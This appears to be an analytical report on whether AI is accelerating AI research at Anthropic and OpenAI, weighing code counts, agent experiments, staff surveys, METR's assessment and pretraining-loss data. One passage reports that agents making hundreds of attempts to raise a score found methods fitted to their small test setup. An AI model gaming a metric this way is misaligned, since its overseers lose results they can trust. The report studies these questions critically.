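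Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but it would be odd to count them as four years of progress, because no manager would have assigned someone to them for that long.

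Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. He noted that others at METR disagree.

In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard textbook model, such an estimate depends on coding's share of the job. The model assumes that research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and reading results, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Output rises with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share. If coding is half the job, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output (the square root of eight). If coding is a third of the job, output doubles, and if it is a quarter, output rises about 1.7 times.

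If code can't replace other work at all, every idea needs a fixed amount of each. As a reader of Kwa's note pointed out, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their code output, because the other work would fill the whole day. Anthropic's engineers far more than doubled theirs. So either code can replace some other work, for example when people test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, or much of the new code does little for research. Both are probably true to some extent, and we can't tell from a line count how much each explains. METR (2026) concluded in July that code production is hard to translate into research productivity.

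### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same speed test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

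The multiples depend heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. A frontier lab has presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from its training code. Comparisons between the multiples are more informative than the absolute numbers, because every model and the person start from the same code. Even so, a 4x result after one working day doesn't show how far a good engineer would get in two weeks.

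The task also suits AI about as well as any research task could, because it has one number to improve, an automatic check and quick feedback. By the spring of 2026, the best models were clearly better than skilled people at this kind of work. A lab has plenty of it, especially in speeding up the programs that run on its chips. But someone has to notice that a piece of code is worth speeding up, and the test doesn't measure that skill.

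### Open-ended research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that gave its agents much more freedom. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Several agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing what they found.

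The problem came with a scale that runs from how well the weak supervisor does on its own to how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. A method's score is the share of that gap it recovers. If the weak model got 60 percent of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers got 80 percent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 percent would have recovered half of the gap.

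Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent.

That is a large difference, but the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, which is cheap for research labour. A lab that can buy ten times the hours at that price has an advantage, even if each hour is worth less than a person's.

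More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. When agents make hundreds of attempts to raise one score, they can easily find methods that suit the particular small models and data they are working with. A researcher who wanted a method for Anthropic's production models would have to do more work, and perhaps start again. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which may be why agents did well here and badly on the conference-paper questions that Salvaggio cites, where human researchers graded the results.

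The experiment is good evidence that agents can run the whole cycle of guessing, testing and revising without help, once someone has given them a well-chosen problem and a way to score their results. That would have been surprising a year earlier. The experiment is much weaker evidence that agents can produce results a lab would use.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn that cost time before the session got back on track. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the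 researcher had the better idea.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. When Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

The 64 percent comes from comparisons with choices that Anthropic selected because they were poor, and almost any sensible alternative has a fair chance against a bad decision. So the figure alone doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The second set is skewed the other way, since a strong choice is hard to improve on. The model's rate on ordinary decisions lies somewhere in between, depending on how often researchers choose poorly. If they chose poorly at one moment in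 ten and well at the other nine, the model would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time. It would have the better idea half the time only if researchers chose poorly at more than two moments in three.

This arithmetic is rough, because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and a suggestion that isn't better than a good decision may still be just as good. Even so, the two results together suggest that the model is more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher. It is worth asking when a researcher is stuck, but a lab that always followed it would often discard a good decision.

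Claude's role as judge is less of a problem than it might seem. Anthropic ran the second set as a check, because a judge that simply favoured Claude would have favoured it there too. The judge's uneven information is harder to correct for. It had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it was comparing an untested idea with a known failure in the first set and with a known success in the second.

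The rise from 51 to 64 percent may be the most important result here. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, so the way Anthropic picked them can't easily explain the improvement. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the improvement continues, the reassuring 20 percent figure will soon be out of date.

### The share of work that Claude leads

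In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for labs to track: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. On the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision. Anthropic gives the example of Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken pipeline, and then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

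Claude writes over 80 percent of the code but leads only 26 percent of the work, because most of that code is for tasks that a person still directs. The 26 percent figure is closer to what people mean when they ask how much AI research is done by AI.

Anthropic's measure also has problems. It sensibly weights tasks by human working time, but some of the underlying ratings come from Claude. It also uses a threshold, so if Claude went from doing 45 percent of a task to doing 55 percent, the whole task would count as "led" by Claude. The measure can therefore jump after a modest change, and it may later flatten out while Claude keeps getting better. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which is remarkable, but that doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

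### Agent use at OpenAI

According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which OpenAI published in September, the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and the figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so they overstate what it pays if it sells at a profit. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

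Agents at OpenAI also now run for more total hours than the staff work, which was not the case until June 2026. In mid-August, the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day a person worked.

These numbers quickly went out of date. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Luke Emberson finds a recent doubling time of about a month. By October, the median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's report on an update OpenAI published in November. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents were then doing an average of 5.7 days of work per researcher each day.

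Spending and running time measure effort, though. Both rise when an agent spends all night on a hopeless approach or when someone switches to a more expensive model. OpenAI also offers some evidence of results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown a lot over that period, which would have raised the number anyway.

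Some of the better evidence is a drop in how often researchers ask colleagues for help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. People rarely stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it somewhere else. These figures are also more credible because nobody collected them to impress anyone.

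OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have also grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share. This fits Anthropic's results on judgement, but deciding what to do takes far fewer words than doing it, so planning would always look small in a count of output.

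In September OpenAI acknowledged that people often stepped in before agents succeeded at longer tasks. Its November figures count tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain, though still useful to OpenAI, may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over rather than from better models.

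In interviews for the update, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. If Codex did help produce those insights, the models have started to contribute to the part of the work that both labs had described as human.

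Outsiders mostly have to take such accounts on trust. In October, Time's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented a report on the labs' self-improvement work as "a rare look" at how they are doing it.

### How much faster staff think they are

It is harder to measure how much AI increases researchers' output than how much they use it, because that requires knowing what they would have produced without it. The labs have mostly asked people to estimate the difference. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

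The reported multipliers have grown quickly. A forum post by wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a lab publishes about a new model) as giving a median of 2x among heavy users. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November informal reports from Anthropic's staff had reached about 12x with the company's internal models. The figures come from different groups, so they don't form a proper trend.

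METR has been the most persistent critic of such surveys. In May 2026 it reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model. METR's fuller *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public cannot see, including this survey.

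That was a different survey from the poll of 130 people. The larger poll answers the complaint about sample size, but not the deeper complaint that people are bad at this kind of estimate. Anthropic used one survey to show that a model could not do very much and the other to show that AI was speeding up its staff a great deal. The two claims are compatible, but a company that can choose when to survey its staff, and what to ask, can find support for either. The stakes are higher now because in November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

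The classic evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from METR's randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen software developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. On average, their estimates of the effect were about 40 percentage points too favourable.

The slowdown result is out of date. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker, and the sixteen developers do not represent the staff of a frontier lab, who know the models unusually well. METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and presented the data in February 2026 as evidence about how AI accelerates developers (METR, 2026). Such trials are becoming harder to run because they need some tasks done without AI for comparison, and this takes more and more extra effort as models improve. METR also suspects that the tasks in both trials lay somewhere between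 what developers would choose to do with AI and what they would choose to do without it, so the results are hard to interpret. But better tools do not by themselves correct people's misjudgment of how much AI helps them, and nobody has shown that people can now judge this accurately.

A survey by METR (2026) shows one way self-reports of AI's benefits can mislead. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big labs, how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful their work had become (value). The median answer for speed was 3x, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question.

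The gap arises because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of days. That is an enormous gain in speed, but the project may hardly have needed a dashboard. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected for this reason to asking labs how much AI speeds up their current work. Anthropic tried to avoid the problem in its poll by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless of AI. METR suspects that staff who answer Anthropic's surveys still think of their present tasks.

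Two details in METR's survey give particular reason to doubt very high estimates. METR's own staff, who know the research on overestimation best, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and even in that case METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample has obvious problems, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

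A 12x speedup is hard to reach. If more than one-twelfth of a researcher's old job still takes as long as before, such as meetings or waiting for experiments, 12x is impossible even if AI does the rest instantly. If the 26 percent of work that Claude led in August took no human time, AI would still have to make people about nine times as fast at the other 74 percent, where by definition it does not lead.

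Cotra takes the number more seriously. She works at METR, though not on its study of Anthropic's pace of progress, and she argues that a pace as fast as the one METR found would require an uplift of very roughly 10x. She stresses that this means each researcher gets through ten days of work in one, which is worth more than a team of ten because ten people get in each other's way. Her argument has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what staff believe about themselves. But it does depend on a model of how labour turns into progress and on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

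OpenAI's November survey suggests a much lower number. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If the colleagues would be gone for the same three months, this implies that six people with agents are about as good as ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7x. The question is hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues. But it makes respondents weigh agents against something they would have to give up, and the result is close to what METR's respondents said about value.

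An uplift of 2x to 4x in the first half of 2026 fits most of this evidence. It is probably higher now with the labs' newest internal models. A typical uplift of 12x seems too high, though it is possible for some people on some kinds of work.

METR has since run an experiment that doesn't rely on people's opinions. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like Anthropic's training-speed test. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

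This was a small pilot on one task, of a kind that suits AI unusually well. It compared two models, so the uplift over having no AI is presumably larger than 1.8x. But nobody has to work without AI, which is the requirement that was making METR's developer trials so expensive. The comparison also measures what a lab gains from a better model, which is what matters for rules on access. Anthropic or OpenAI could run it on their own staff with an unreleased model, and it would take one working day per participant.

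## Whether AI progress has become faster, and why

Researchers who get more done do not necessarily produce better models sooner. Until November 2026, people outside the labs had to judge whether models were improving faster almost entirely from the test scores of released products. That month, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both sets of data suggest that progress has become faster, but neither gives the public much evidence about why.

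### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessors, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

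The scores for models that Anthropic never released were especially valuable, because someone who watches only product launches will date a lab's progress too late. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access. But METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

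METR controlled the methods and the conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove non-public information from the published version. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. None of this is a reason to think the numbers are wrong, but an assessor that needs a company's goodwill for future access is not fully independent.

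### How an index merges many tests into one scale

METR needed a measure that works for models from both 2024 and 2026. A single benchmark rarely does, because tests that were hard in 2024 are now too easy to separate the best models, and the 2024 models would have scored close to zero on tests that do separate them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, gets round this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes how it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the usual form of such a model, every AI model has an ability A, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a number s for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

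score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50 percent. If s is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty gets 73 percent and a model two units above it gets 88 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores.

Models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark. The middling model's results link the two benchmarks, so the old and new models can be compared.

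Anthropic built its own version, AECI, which draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not equivalent to scores on the public index. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives the top scores on Epoch AI's. Coding and agent tasks matter more for AI research, which makes Anthropic's version the better one for this purpose.

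In both versions, the method ranks models well, but ability has no natural unit, so the size of each step depends on the mathematical form and on assumptions about how hard the tests are. The same rise in scores counts as more progress if the newest benchmarks are assumed to be much harder than the old ones, and less if only a bit harder. This hardly affects which model ranks best, but it matters a great deal for the claim that progress has doubled, because that claim compares the size of recent steps with that of earlier ones.

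### About twice as fast

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from none. Judging by the index alone, a speed-up is likely, but its size is uncertain.

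Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. In that case, the true acceleration is probably nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' scores would then overstate their models' ability and distort the scale, and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

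Anthropic's progress may have settled into a faster pace or simply made one jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored nearly six points above Anthropic's earlier trend of about 14 points a year, putting it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend. Mythos Preview could therefore be the result of one exceptional training run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models but thinks the internal ones rule it out. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR was more cautious, saying that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

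Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, though the company was slow to say so. In August it said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is a fair complaint, since nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

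METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the staff changed their minds in response to data, their conclusion deserves a bit more trust than if they had predicted it.

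The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. News coverage tended to leave out this condition. For example, a summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR itself says the link between benchmark scores and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

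### How much of it comes from AI

METR also concludes that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Unlike the speed-up, which is a rough measurement, the 80 percent figure is the team's guess after weighing everything it saw, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, then under this guess AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would still run at about 1.2 times the old rate, because of hiring, better methods or luck. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This calculation adds the effects of the causes. In practice they probably multiply, since an extra researcher contributes more when each researcher has good agents, and then there is no unique way to divide the credit.

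The public evidence that AI caused the acceleration consists mostly of ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also calls the 80 percent figure tentative but considers the central finding significant despite its limits.

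In the interviews, one researcher said that colleagues had often left ideas untested when coding one up would have taken a day or more, and that with AI they now test far more of them. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up comes from AI, so an outside figure of 80 percent should be treated as very uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect would therefore have to come from helping people.

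Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said the details were confidential and could help rival labs move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which a reader would need to check the 80 percent figure. To separate AI's effect from that of hiring, for example, a reader would want to compare the monthly improvement in Anthropic's algorithms with its headcount and its use of agents. Readers can't do this without the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress. Even Cotra, who works at METR, has seen only the public version, and she writes that the reasons for this judgement have been redacted.

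The commercial reason for secrecy is believable, because any rival could use a list of what limits Anthropic's research and which changes helped. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. But even with full publication, any division of the credit would still be an estimate, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI to compare against. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain about it as its own.

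### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Data from another company, OpenAI, do not depend on benchmarks. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half and 1.39 if it always gives it one quarter, so lower is better. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

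Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what makes modern AI useful builds on this ability to predict, and that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked Pachocki for sharing "More than Anthropic did!"

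OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on the same text, which was taken from its own code and kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. Much of any text is easy to predict, so the improvement has to come from the hard parts, and a small average gain can accompany a large change in what the models can do.

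METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the result does not depend on it.

Under the usual scaling laws, the yearly drop in loss should shrink if compute grows at a steady rate, because loss approaches a floor and each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of what remains above it. For example, if the loss starts 0.4 above the floor and a tenth of the remaining gap disappears each year, the loss drops by 0.04 in the first year but only about 0.026 in the fifth. A yearly drop that instead becomes seven times larger needs an explanation. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) presents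 the data as rare evidence from a closed lab against the idea that pretraining had run out of gains.

Nobody has shown that equal drops in loss bring equal gains in ability, so the sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. It also cannot be compared with METR's figure of 1.9, which is on a different scale.

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before the break, so the models after GPT-4 must have lowered it little on average. OpenAI's models still improved during this time. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. For a couple of years, OpenAI's improvements came mostly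 from a stage of training that this measure does not cover. Part of the later drop may reflect a return to pretraining larger models, which would lower the loss even without new discoveries.

Another limitation is that the test text consists entirely of OpenAI's code. If a lab adds more and better code to its training data, its loss on this text will fall faster than its loss on, say, legal documents. Anthropic has since shared its own loss measurements. Much of this doubt would go away if both companies scored their models on the same public text and reported the training compute for each model.

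The loss record rules out the suspicion that the Anthropic result only reflects tuning models to pass popular benchmarks. Such tuning will not make a model much better at predicting unseen code, but OpenAI's models suddenly got better at this. At least some of the acceleration in 2026 is therefore not an artefact of tests.

### More compute, new methods, better test-taking

Spending on compute could explain an acceleration in AI progress only if that spending had started growing faster. Labs are spending enormous sums on chips, but the spending was already growing quickly before October 2025. METR saw Anthropic's figures and says the growth did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

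If that is right, algorithmic progress had to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about elevenfold a year before rounding, with hardware and spending contributing a factor of 3.75 and algorithms a factor of 3. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth, or about 127-fold, into one. If hardware and spending still contributed 3.75, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 34 a year instead of 3, which is about 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra reaches a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times, with her own assumptions. These figures assume that index points track the logarithm of effective compute, which is only roughly true, but they give a sense of how much of the speedup better algorithms would have to explain.

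METR's statement concerns only the compute used for training. More chips for testing ideas could also have contributed to faster progress, but the details about bottlenecks that might show how much have been redacted.

New training methods are the most serious alternative to the explanation that AI is speeding up its own development, because they have accelerated progress before. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and it was as large as the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. People had found a better way to train models, and the models of 2024 were far too weak to have caused the acceleration by doing research.

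Such a gain can also run out. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so labs could scale it up very quickly until it used as much compute as pretraining. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. A burst of progress in 2026 could likewise come from a new method whose effect will fade. The loss record suggests that any such method lies at least partly in pretraining. AI may itself have helped find the method, since OpenAI says its coding agent contributed key insights to the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

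*Tuning to benchmarks.* Labs can train on tasks that resemble the tests. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, so there is less temptation to tune to them to impress the public, but teams still tend to work towards the numbers their managers watch. The 2024 acceleration also appeared in METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, where it was smaller, at 40 percent. Both measures rely heavily on programming and other tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

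Saturation could instead cause an index with too few hard tests to understate the acceleration. When a model already gets 97 percent of a test right, a large gain in ability barely changes its score, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November evaluation of public models, also states in its full title that measuring these capabilities is becoming harder.

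### Where the comparison starts

The ratio between the rates of progress in two periods depends heavily on the date chosen to separate them. METR acknowledges that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

The public index shows how strong this effect can be. Epoch AI lists a record score of 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 150.0 for GPT-5 that August, 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Drawing straight lines between these points gives two quite different stories:

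| Where the old period ends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 10.9 | 20.2 | 1.9 |

Moving the boundary by two months turns no acceleration into almost a doubling, because the record barely changed in between. This method is cruder than METR's, which fits a trend to many models, and the scores stop before Mythos Preview, so the result is not evidence that Anthropic's acceleration is an illusion. But METR also places its boundary in October 2025, and it would be useful to see the result for several other dates.

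The baseline is also unusual because it begins in March 2024, at almost the same time as the earlier acceleration in the public index. METR therefore compared the past year with a period that was already fast by historical standards. Using 2022 and 2023 as the baseline would give a much larger number, perhaps close to four if Anthropic's history resembled the public index. The estimate could therefore be too high if the baseline period was unusually slow for Anthropic, or too low if it was unusually fast for the field.

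### Looking for the effect in discoveries

One way to avoid the problems of indexes is to count the discoveries that AI helps people make. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR (August 2026), examines public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. A new proof or a faster algorithm has value whether or not any lab trained for it, and anyone can inspect the record.

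Counts of discoveries are also hard to interpret. The number of software flaws reported in a year depends on how many people look for them and which ones they report. A count also gives trivial and important results the same weight. Discoveries also lag behind the release of new models, because a model has to reach the people working on a problem and then succeed. A study from August could not include anything found in the autumn.

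Cybersecurity and mathematics also bear only indirectly on AI research, because a surge of proofs would show that models had become more useful, not that labs were building the next ones faster. Algorithms are more directly relevant. In April METR had looked at an even more relevant case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It separated the improvements made by people from those made by agents. METR tried to answer the same question about credit at Anthropic, but the speedrun is far smaller and every entry is open to inspection.

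## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

METR concluded that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The pace could stay doubled, keep rising, or fall back as the remaining problems get harder. Better AI adds research labour, but each discovery is harder to make than the last. Economists had modelled these opposing effects long before anyone applied the model to AI.

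### A model of software progress

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. For AI, let S be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much capability it gets from each unit of training compute. If S doubles, the lab can train an equally good model with half the compute. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute. Then

growth rate of S = c × S^(−b) × (L^a × K^(1−a))^m

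The constant c only sets the units. The part in brackets combines labour and compute into research effort, and a is the weight of labour, so at a = 0.5 the two count equally. The exponent m gives the returns to effort. At m = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and below 1 the growth rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At b = 0.5, once software is four times as good, the same effort yields half the growth rate.

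If staff and chips stay fixed, progress slows whenever b is above zero. Labs have avoided this by adding both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier labs has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year.

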